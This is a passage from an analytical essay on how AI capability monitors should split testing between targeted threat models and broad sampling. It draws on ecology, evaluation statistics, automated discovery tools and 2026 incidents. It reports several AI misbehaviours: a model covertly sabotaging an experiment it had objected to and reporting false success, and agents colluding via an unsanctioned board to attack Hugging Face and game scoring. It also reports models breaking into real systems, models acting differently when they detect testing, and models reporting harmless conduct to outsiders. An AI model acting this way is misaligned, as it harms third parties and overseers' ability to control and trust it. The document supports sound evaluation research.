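With 50 domains, the true pass rate in a domain would have to rise from 50% to about 94% for the monitor to detect the change reliably. A rise from 50% to 70% would trigger an alarm only about a quarter of the time. A starting rate of 50% is the least favourable case because chance variation is greatest there. But even if the old model could pass none of the tasks, the new one would need a true pass rate of almost a third for reliable detection.

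The last column shows that a small test gives little reassurance, since a model that fails all 20 tasks might still be able to pass 16% of tasks like them. The usual formula misses this because it gives an error of zero whenever a model fails or passes everything. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula produces error bars that are too narrow on small tests. The table uses the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend.

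A monitor can detect smaller differences between models without adding tasks. Miller recommends giving both models the same tasks and comparing their scores task by task, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the detectable differences fall to about 4, 9 and 31 points. Running each task several times also helps, but in Miller's worked example, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, it removes at most two thirds of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks can reduce it.

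Other problems make thin tests look more precise than they are. Several questions about the same passage or problem provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistical tool for evaluators, notes that even with a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap is often within the noise.

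Testing many domains also increases the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed in any of the 50 domains, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm, but the chance that none of them raises one is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The monitor would raise at least one false alarm 92% of the time, and two or three on average. Testing each domain at the 0.1% level would bring the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%. But by the same formula, the detectable difference would rise to about 65 points, which is more than the 50 points that a model starting at 50% could gain.

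Defenders of broad sampling can partly answer this by pooling the results. The average over all 1,000 tasks still reveals a general improvement of about 6 points, however many domains the tasks come from. Such improvements are probably common, since scores in different domains tend to rise together. Pooling is much worse at finding a jump in one narrow area, because a 44-point rise in one of the 50 domains moves the overall average by less than a point.

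Retesting removes most of the false alarms. The monitor runs a larger set of fresh tasks in each domain that raised an alarm, because reusing the original tasks might reproduce a lucky result. If the second test also uses the 5% level, the chance that any false alarm survives both rounds is about 12%. At 250 new tasks per alarm, checking the false alarms would take an average of about 625 tasks per model. Retesting also lets the monitor use a more sensitive first test. At a 20% significance level, the first test would catch a rise from 50% to 70% about half the time, but it would also produce about ten false alarms to check.

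If no earlier model could do a certain kind of task at all, a single genuine success is important, and the monitor doesn't need to measure a difference. A model that can pass 10% of such tasks has an 88% chance of passing at least one out of 20. Someone would have to rule out a leaked answer or a scoring error, but that takes little work compared with a full study. Small tests can therefore be good at catching the first appearance of an ability, but following its gradual rise towards a capability threshold requires many tasks in one domain.

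### Surprises from targeted studies

Another of Nichols and Williams's arguments against funding surveillance is that targeted work also turns up surprises. The survey that managers use to set duck-hunting rules revealed an unexpected decline in another species, the pintail, in the late 1970s and 1980s. This was a by-product discovery, a surprise from a study designed to find something else. If targeted studies produced as many of these discoveries as broad ones, a monitor could get the benefits of both from targeted studies alone.

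The most famous example in ecology comes from Hubbard Brook, an experimental forest in New Hampshire. In 1963, Gene Likens, Herbert Bormann and two colleagues began measuring the nutrients that entered and left small forested valleys. They collected rain because it was one of the inputs. In an essay for the Blue Planet Prize, an environmental award, Likens recalls that the first sample was surprisingly acidic, with a pH of 4.25. (A later paper he co-wrote gives 3.7.) Nobody on the team knew why the rain was so acidic or what that meant.

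The team needed years of further sampling, at Hubbard Brook and elsewhere in the north-eastern United States, to recognise that the acidity was unusual and important. They eventually linked it to sulphur dioxide from burning fossil fuels. They needed 18 years of continuous records to establish a reliable trend. The data later contributed to the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act.

Hubbard Brook supports Nichols and Williams only in part. The study had a clear question, and without that question nobody would have been analysing the rain. But the team measured every input to the valley, whether or not they expected it to be interesting, and kept measuring for decades. A study designed to answer one narrow question as cheaply as possible might have left out the rain or stopped after a few years.

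In *Improved probability of detection of ecological "surprises"*, Lindenmayer, Likens and colleagues (2010) draw a similarly mixed lesson from Hubbard Brook and three other long-running projects. They believe that good questions and careful experimental design make surprises easier to detect. They also recommend long records, several kinds of research in the same place, and some work driven by curiosity rather than by fixed deliverables. They warn that researchers who never question their assumptions may find only what they are looking for. Their evidence is limited because they chose four projects that they had led and that had all produced surprises. This sample cannot show how often targeted studies find nothing unexpected, or whether broad ones would have done better. That comparison is central to *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, the formal reply to Nichols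 and Williams by Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010).

Hubbard Brook suggests an inexpensive way for AI monitors to improve targeted testing. An evaluator who is already paying for a long cyber or biology trial can keep the full logs, not just the final score, and have someone read them for behaviour the trial was not designed to measure. This makes by-product discoveries more likely without adding a domain. It cannot reveal abilities that the trial gives the model no reason to use.

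### Widening the list

Every list of hazards is incomplete, so a monitor that tests only for listed hazards will miss some. Supporters of concentration can accept this and still resist broad sampling, because a monitor can lengthen its list by searching systematically for hazards without running tests, then measure the most serious ones in depth. None of the twelve company frameworks that SaferAI scored includes such a search, so the frameworks have plenty of room to improve.

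Wisakanto and colleagues describe in detail how to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power use this method to estimate how likely a chain of events is to end in disaster. At a nuclear plant, for example, safety analysts trace the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. General-purpose AI lacks the long failure records and separable parts that make this possible, so assessors using the AI version make rough estimates, often to the nearest power of ten, and put more effort into finding the hazards.

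The assessment starts from four categories: a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of society or nature it could harm. Each category divides into narrower aspects and eventually into individual hazards. The assessor takes one aspect at a time and asks what new harm would become possible if that aspect reached the highest plausible level for the system while everything else stayed the same. The assessor also considers the harm the system could do by performing well and by making mistakes.

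The next step is to look for dangerous combinations. Skilled reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system might together allow an attack that no two of them would. Fifty aspects form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so the method covers pairs systematically but relies on catalogues of known and imagined threats for larger groups.

For each hazard, the assessor traces a pathway to harm, either by starting from a capability and working out where it might lead or by starting from a disaster and identifying the capabilities it would require. The assessor then estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it. If a capability has a 50% chance of existing, a 2% chance of being misused if it exists, and a 10% chance of causing the harm if someone misuses it, the pathway has a probability of one in a thousand. Combining this probability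 with an estimate of severity gives a level of risk that the monitor can compare with those of other hazards. A high-ranking hazard that nobody is testing for is a good candidate for targeted measurement.

This is a strong answer to the objection that concentration means looking only at familiar dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth in their analysis, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A monitor can analyze a broad range of hazards this way and still limit testing to a few domains. The analysis takes considerable expert time, but it doesn't require dividing a fixed supply of test tasks among fifty domains.

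The method still depends on assessors' imagination to turn a category into a specific hazard. Using the categories, an assessor would consider, for instance, how a system's knowledge of psychology could affect financial markets, but one who can't think of an answer will move on. Wisakanto and colleagues provide example hazards but say that assessors must add their own, and they acknowledge that the examples may anchor people's thinking. They propose drawing on incident databases, outside experts and suggestions from language models. These sources can add threats that others have already noticed, and may prompt a few new ones.

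Wisakanto and colleagues also say that their method cannot fully address unknown unknowns, and they leave it to future studies to examine how well it covers the possible hazards. Until those studies are done, people choosing what to monitor cannot tell whether a search that is thorough on paper has found most of the important threats or only the ones that were easiest to imagine.

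## The case for broad sampling and how it is done

Assessors who search for hazards on paper can find only those they imagine. Broad sampling starts with the models instead and assesses danger only after the results are in.

### Gaps in expert lists

Broad sampling requires much less imagination than writing a threat model. A tester who includes a task on scheduling freight trains may reveal a new ability without any idea how someone could misuse it.

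Estimating how much danger the experts' lists leave out requires judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-caused risks at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He gave the same figure for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals. Unforeseen risks account for about 18% of the sum of his estimates for human-caused risks.

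These figures come from Ord's overall judgement rather than a calculation. He supports the unforeseen share mainly with a historical argument that if scientists in 1930 had listed the existential risks of the coming century, they would have missed most of the ones that worry people now. Ord warns that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimate also covers every technology over a whole century, so an AI monitor can't use it to work out how much of next year's AI risk is unmodeled, but it is a reason not to assume that the unmodeled part is negligible.

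Even a large gap would not prove that broad sampling can fill it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) write in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that independent tests often find things that developers' own testers miss when they concentrate on known threat models. The paper gives no figures for this, and a fair comparison of the two kinds of testing would do much to settle the dispute.

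### Uneven progress

Because AI progress is uneven across domains, a model could become dangerous in one that nobody tests while its scores in the monitored domains barely change. According to Kapoor and colleagues, for example, agents can keep a long coding project on track, but the tasks they can handle by looking at a screen and clicking are ten to a hundred times shorter than those they can handle in text.

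This example, however, shows an unexpected weakness, as do most published examples of jagged progress. A threat would require a model to be unexpectedly strong in a neglected domain while looking ordinary elsewhere. That may be less common, since scores in different domains tend to rise together. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, ran a small model, Llama3-8B, on 1,330 tasks that they had generated for the much stronger GPT-4o. The small model's abilities were almost entirely a subset of GPT-4o's. This result fits the pattern, but it is weak evidence about models of similar strength because these two were so far apart.

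Uneven progress is therefore a good argument for taking a cheap look at many domains, but not for giving them all the same attention.

### Records that can confirm a suspicion

A wide record can be useful even if it is never the first to reveal a threat. Wintle and colleagues divide the handling of a surprise into discovery, hypothesis formation, corroboration and response, and most of their examples are of corroboration.

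Observers in Tasmania have counted mammals by spotlight along the state's roads every year since 1975. The surveys let officials monitor threatened species, regulate hunting and judge whether conservation measures were working. They were not designed to track disease, but when a facial cancer began spreading among Tasmanian devils, researchers used the counts to link it to a fall in the population. The researchers could press for action without waiting for a separate study, which would have been difficult because the disease spread so fast that uninfected populations were hard to find for comparison.

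Property owners in the eastern United States were the first to notice white-nose syndrome, a disease that has devastated bats. Wildlife agencies were already counting threatened bat species, and had counted some other species in the process. Their records showed how large and rapid the decline was. Wintle and colleagues argue that the response might have come much later without those records.

The bat survey confirmed a problem that someone else had discovered. Similarly, people had reported the decline of grassland birds before a national survey established it. Wintle and colleagues also picked their cases because the surveys had proved useful, so the cases cannot show how many surveys never do. They acknowledge that such a programme is also harder to defend because statisticians can't calculate its power to detect an effect that nobody has yet thought of.

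An AI monitor could build a similar record by running a wide set of tasks on every new model and saving the full transcripts. If a bank reported that AI agents had become good at impersonating its staff, the monitor could search two years of transcripts for signs of the ability and estimate when it appeared, without waiting for someone to design a proper test. Developers' data on how people use their models could serve the same purpose.

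But an evaluator can often run a new test on an old AI model, whereas an ecologist can't go back and count the Tasmanian devils of 1990. Old records are therefore less valuable in AI than in ecology. They matter most when the developer has withdrawn the model or when the original task used the live internet. Kapoor and colleagues point out that results from an internet-based test are no longer comparable a year later, because agents can find more information online.

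### Random draws from a list of tasks

The simplest way to sample broadly is to draw tasks at random from a long list. This list, the sampling frame, might be an official catalogue of the tasks in each occupation or a pool of existing test questions. The monitor draws a fixed number of entries, turns each into something a model can attempt and an evaluator can score, and gives every model the same set. This yields an estimate, with a known margin of error, of how much of the whole list a model can do. Because the selection is random, the monitor's hunches about where danger lies cannot bias it.

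Most broad benchmarks do not sample from a larger list of tasks. MMLU, a popular test covering 57 subjects, takes its questions from academic and professional exams. A high score shows that a model is good at those exams, but there is no larger list of tasks to which the result applies.

Random draws often miss anything rare in the sampling frame. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) pooled 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to find out which risks the questions covered. By their count, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. A random draw of 600 questions from this pool would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. To raise the chance to 95%, a monitor would have to draw about 31,500 questions.

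The usual remedy is to divide the frame into groups and draw a minimum number from each. Prandi and colleagues did this when they needed a small sample for experts to label by hand. Sampling in proportion to size would have drawn only two questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so they took 30. This works well for known groups, but an ability nobody has thought of will not have its own group and remains as easy to miss as before.

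### Open-ended testing by experts

In open-ended expert red-teaming, the monitor gives specialists access to a model, preferably a version that rarely refuses, and asks them to look for anything worrying. Unlike a fixed set of tasks, this lets them follow up on an odd answer by rephrasing the question, providing a tool or trying something harder. They return worked examples and written judgements rather than a score.

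The open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues recommend closely resemble this method. An agent attempts one long, realistic task, often with real users or services. People step in if it meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and they read the logs closely afterwards. The aim is to find out what an agent can do at its best, since an ability that appears only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread.

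For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's compliance forms, than in the programming. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, at a cost of $25. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, which was losing track of some login details.

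The logs showed two surprising behaviours that a test recording only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed. The agent made up a telephone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help. While waiting for Apple's decision, it also reorganised its work without prompting, which cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

When Kapoor and colleagues chose the task, they already suspected that agents might flood app stores with spam, and they warned Apple four weeks before publishing. In that sense the trial tested a mild threat model, and its unexpected findings were by-products. Open-ended testing would start without such a suspicion, but testers would still have to choose a starting point, probably something they know.

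The trial cost about $1,000, mostly for repeatedly checking Apple's review queue, and took about eight hours of staff time to set up. At the same rate, one trial in each of 50 domains would cost $50,000 and take 400 hours to prepare. That is far less than the $1.9 million Active Site's laboratory trial cost, but it leaves out the time specialists would spend reading the logs. Some trials also cost far more, such as the roughly $20,000 one in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run).

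The results are hard to compare or repeat. With one run per task, chance differences between runs can exceed the differences between models, so Kapoor and colleagues advise against using such trials to rank models. A single success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen. The logs of a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and even automated analysis may overlook something important.

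### Automated capability discovery

Automated methods make it possible to try thousands of tasks without paying someone to write each one. Lu, Hu and Clune use one AI model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. Their algorithm, Automated Capability Discovery, keeps an archive of tasks and repeats the following steps:

1. The program shows the scientist a selection of tasks from the archive and asks for an interesting new one. The archive starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
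2. The scientist writes the task as a short piece of code, with two versions of the problem, instructions for the subject and a scoring rule. If the problem has a single right answer, the code checks for it. Otherwise a judge model, GPT-4o, decides whether the subject succeeded.
3. The program tries the task on the subject and reports the result. The scientist has up to five rounds of revision in which to correct mistakes and adjust the difficulty.
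4. The program finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. GPT-4o compares the new task with these five and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject attempts each accepted task five times, reasoning step by step, and needs a success rate of at least 60% to pass. The archive stores consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as failure modes.

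After 5,000 rounds, the program clusters the archived tasks by similarity, and the scientist writes a report on the subject's strengths and weaknesses. Lu and colleagues tried three pairs of models.

| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Clusters | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | $450 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 | Slightly under $450 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | $675 |

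When GPT-4o tested itself, each task that survived the novelty filter cost about 34 cents. GPT-4o solved a new version of a famous logic puzzle with 17 clues, yet gave the wrong answer when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. Near the end of the 5,000-round run, about a fifth of the scientist model's proposals were still new enough to keep, so it had not run out of new tasks.

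Running the same scientist for longer may not widen the search much. Three shorter runs with different random starting points explored roughly the same areas. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it makes the results stable, but it also means that repeated runs will not find what a scientist tends to miss. Changing the scientist made more difference. Claude Sonnet 3.5 covered most of the areas that GPT-4o had explored and added many others, from quantum-inspired biology to languages for imaginary species. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists together.

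They also paid people to check the tasks from GPT-4o's test of itself. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automated scores (the F1 score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the automated scoring was somewhat lenient, and agreement was worst on the hardest tasks. As difficulty rose, the success rate fell steeply according to the reviewers but hardly changed according to the automated scoring. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because a dangerous new ability would probably involve tasks that were previously too hard for any model.

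Identifying the surprising results was even harder. Lu and colleagues asked paid participants which results surprised them, but the participants marked about 37% of the tasks, too many to be useful. The model's own guesses about what people would find surprising were unreliable. So although Lu and colleagues had automated the production of evidence, they chose which examples to report by hand.

The experiments used models that are long out of date, and every task was a single exchange of text. A stronger scientist model would presumably invent better tasks, but nothing in the method steers it towards dangerous ones. The 25 clusters from GPT-4o's test of itself include recipes, poetry and musical notation, and none is named after a listed hazard.

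A monitor can save money by predicting some results instead of testing everything. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had a model divide mathematics into 78 abilities and write roughly 109 problems for each. They placed similar abilities close together on a map and assumed that the model being tested would perform about equally well on neighbouring ones. Their system tests a few abilities, estimates the scores for the rest, and then tests whichever ability would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In a trial on OpenAI's o3-mini, the system could test only half the abilities, and its predictions for the other half improved as it tested more.

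This is an efficient way to fill in a smooth map, but a monitor is looking for isolated peaks. The system's uncertainty about an untested ability *x* is

V(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**

where *k* measures how similar two abilities are, **k** lists the similarities between *x* and the tested abilities, **K** contains the similarities among the tested abilities, σ² is the noise in the scores and **I** is the identity matrix. The scores themselves do not appear in the formula. If the measure of similarity stays fixed, an astonishingly high score will not make the system look more closely at related abilities. Afkanpour and colleagues mention an alternative rule that favours abilities with a high predicted score as well as high uncertainty. This would suit a search for danger better, although it could still overlook a peak surrounded by low scores.

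More recent systems concentrate on finding and explaining errors. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides a limited budget between exploring new areas and looking more closely at those where a model has already failed, then groups the errors into recurring patterns. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends this work to agents, collecting 1,244 explained failures from 22 combinations of model and software. These explanations help developers fix a product, but a monitor looking for danger needs a list of things that models can unexpectedly do, and would have to redirect the search towards successes.

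### Automated auditing agents

A model may also be dangerous because of what it tends to do. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that searches for troubling behaviour. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools while the model under test responds. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts for traits such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

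Anthropic's first trial used 111 seeds on 14 models. Several models tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, a behaviour Anthropic had first described in its assessment of Claude 4. Anthropic followed this broad search with a targeted study that changed one feature of the situation at a time. The models were more likely to act if their instructions gave them more freedom or if the organisation's leaders were involved. Some tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy.

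Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri's coverage still depends on its seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seeds to 181, adding situations such as collusion between agents. Researchers come up with seeds by brainstorming, reading about real incidents and talking to colleagues, much as people think up threat models. But a seed can be much vaguer than a threat model, and the auditor fills in details that the seed's author did not plan.

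Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in real use. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that catches implausible behaviour by the auditor. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. But the more realistic scenarios also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models failed to notice them.

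*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to explore a range of simulated workplaces. In one, an agent had objected to an AI experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. In one of the covert runs, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

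These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different version might have brought out the same behaviour in another model. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also finds that the auditor's results can depend on the context it receives. And because Petri measures behaviour, it can completely miss an ability that a well-behaved model never uses, such as being very good at sabotage.

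### How many tests can still leave gaps

*Bench-2-CoP* shows that the number of questions is a poor guide to coverage. Prandi and colleagues sorted 194,955 questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to consider. They used a language model to do the sorting, after comparing its labels with experts' labels on 597 questions and finding substantial agreement. Several capabilities obviously connected to severe harm hardly appeared in the questions.

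| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

MMLU alone supplied 115,700 of the questions, yet only 29 of them concerned offensive cyber and 16 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The total apparently includes practice questions, since the standard MMLU test has only about 14,000. Counts for the larger categories can also mislead. The study reports that 88% of the questions are relevant to harmful manipulation, but that figure includes questions about bias and false statements. The study treats an ordinary wrong answer to a factual question as a sign of a tendency to make things up. Only the 642 questions in the table,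 about 0.3% of the total, test manipulation directly.

The study also exaggerates the gaps in developers' testing. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, although programming is a large part of AI research, and SecureBio's biology tests, which their survey lists as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. They also could not include confidential evaluations. Their finding is about six popular benchmarks, so it would be wrong to conclude that nobody tests for these dangers.

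The gaps were visible only because the EU had listed capabilities to look for. Nobody can check for unmodeled threats this way, because nobody can count the questions about an ability that no one has thought of. But if a pool of almost 200,000 questions barely covers several well-known hazards, its size is no reason to expect it to cover unknown ones.

Automated discovery still has a sampling frame, even though it has no fixed list of questions. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the frame consisted of tasks the scientist could generate and express as a single text exchange. However long the program ran, it could not find abilities that emerge only over days of work or when several agents cooperate. The scientist's own ability may also limit the search. If the subject is much stronger, the scientist may be unable to create tasks at the edge of the subject's abilities or to judge whether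 an answer is right.

### From a surprise to a threat model

Some surprises are easy to interpret. When the iPhone app trial showed that an agent could get through Apple's review process, Kapoor and colleagues could see at once how a spammer might use that. Most surprises are harder to interpret. For example, nobody can tell from a model's skill at inventing languages for imaginary species whether the same skill would help anyone cause harm. To find out, an analyst has to write a threat model that considers who might use the ability and what they could already do without it. Broad sampling still gives the analyst the advantage of knowing that the ability exists.

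An attack might combine several ordinary skills, and a search that reports only unusual results would miss each of them. Broad sampling therefore cannot replace the systematic search for dangerous combinations that Wisakanto and colleagues propose.

The analysis could easily become the most expensive part of the programme. If people found 37% of the results surprising, a run that kept 1,330 tasks would produce about 490 surprises. An analyst who spent half an hour on each would need about six weeks.

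## Where recent AI surprises were first noticed

If an analyst must spend half an hour on every odd result, it matters how often broad testing has found important surprises. Since early 2025, AI developers have encountered several abilities and behaviours they did not expect. Readers can usually work out from published accounts who noticed each one first, what kind of test they were using, and how much warning the test gave.

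### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first.

Anthropic's own security researchers found Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, using tests built for cybersecurity. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to write exploits (working attacks) for known flaws in the Firefox browser. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than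 at exploiting them. The company had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the increase to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic was monitoring cyberattack capabilities, but version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect five days before the announcement, had no capability threshold for them. In the model's system card, the safety report published with a new model, Anthropic says the policy did not require it to restrict access. The company chose a cautious response anyway, but the policy would not have required less cautious leaders to do the same.

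Even within cybersecurity, some tests barely showed the improvement. Mythos Preview solved every task Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so that benchmark could not measure further progress. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws, the score rose from 67% to 83%. The improvement was obvious only in tests of exploit development. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned that the model could combine partial exploits into complete attacks. A monitor that had chosen the right domain but relied on Cybench and CyberGym could have badly underestimated the change.

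Outside testers confirmed the advance but found more continuity with earlier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploiting flaws but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them. Companies reported far more flaws after its release, but they had also started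 spending far more on looking for them.

Broad measurement did provide a hint. Early signs during training suggested the model would have very strong general abilities, so Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. That use began on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The company also combined hundreds of benchmarks into an index of general ability that places models and tests on one scale of difficulty. Anthropic's recent progress on this index was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison started.

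A general alarm of this kind could have led a monitor to test more thoroughly in every domain, but it would not have shown that cybersecurity needed the closest look. The index was also imprecise, because few of its benchmarks were hard enough for the new model. Even this very broad measurement served a threat model Anthropic had already stated, since the company calculated the change of pace to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research.

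### Astra

OpenAI's surprise in August came in cybersecurity, a domain that had been on its list since 2023 and already had thresholds. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that expert assessments and a few days of internal tests had left the company unable to rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, while the model was still unreleased. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, so it had known for six months that the next threshold might be approaching.

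The automated tests were not enough to settle the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of flaws in the JavaScript engine that Google's Chrome browser uses. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

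The Astra delay is the strongest case for targeted measurement. The tests followed a stated threat model and produced a result before release, and OpenAI's framework specified a response. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. As it prepared the release, OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners the most advanced cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Broad sampling would probably have added little, though the same tests also revealed a large advance in coding.

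### The Hugging Face break-in

A month earlier, OpenAI had noticed behavior in a cyber evaluation that the evaluation was not designed to measure. The test, ExploitGym, gives agents known flaws in real software and scores whether they can exploit them. In July 2026, agents taking the test attacked Hugging Face's systems instead. In August, METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

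ExploitGym doesn't score cooperation, so the agents' large-scale coordination was discovered as a by-product. OpenAI's tracked list included cyberattack, but neither that list nor its research list included coordination among agents. Others had already thought of it. Anthropic's Petri 2.0, for example, included scenarios about collusion between agents.

The incident is also a poor example of early warning, because an outside company had already suffered a break-in. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

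A broad set of short tasks would probably have missed the coordination too, since most such tests give each task to a single agent. Closer monitoring of the agents' activity had a better chance of catching it. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. That figure is useful for budgeting for incidental discoveries, although the spending also covers the ability to stop a dangerous run.

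OpenAI soon built a test for the surprising behaviour. It gave models ExploitGym's hardest tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Once someone has seen a behaviour, building a specific test for it can be fairly easy.

Anthropic also learned how its models tended to behave from tests of their cyber capabilities. Between July and September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that such incidents had created.

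### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the algorithms or give exact dates in the statement.

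Cryptography is broadly part of cybersecurity, but developers' published cyber tests had barely covered breaking real ciphers. Cybench includes cryptographic puzzles, but their designers planted the weaknesses for contestants to find. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to exploits and attacks on well-protected systems and doesn't mention ciphers. The academic paper *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) had already tested whether models could decrypt text, including text encrypted with RSA and AES, two of the most widely used methods. Decrypting text is a different task from finding a new flaw in a cipher's design.

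The first systematic public test of that skill was *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026). It contains 191 real cryptographic designs, most of them entries in competitions to choose official standards. A model receives a design's source code and submits a program that attacks it. The evaluator runs the program against fresh secret keys, so a lucky guess or a persuasive but false argument does not count. Five recent models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 designs for which practical attacks were already known. They also found some apparently new attacks, including one that recovers the full secret key of an encryption scheme called SpoC.

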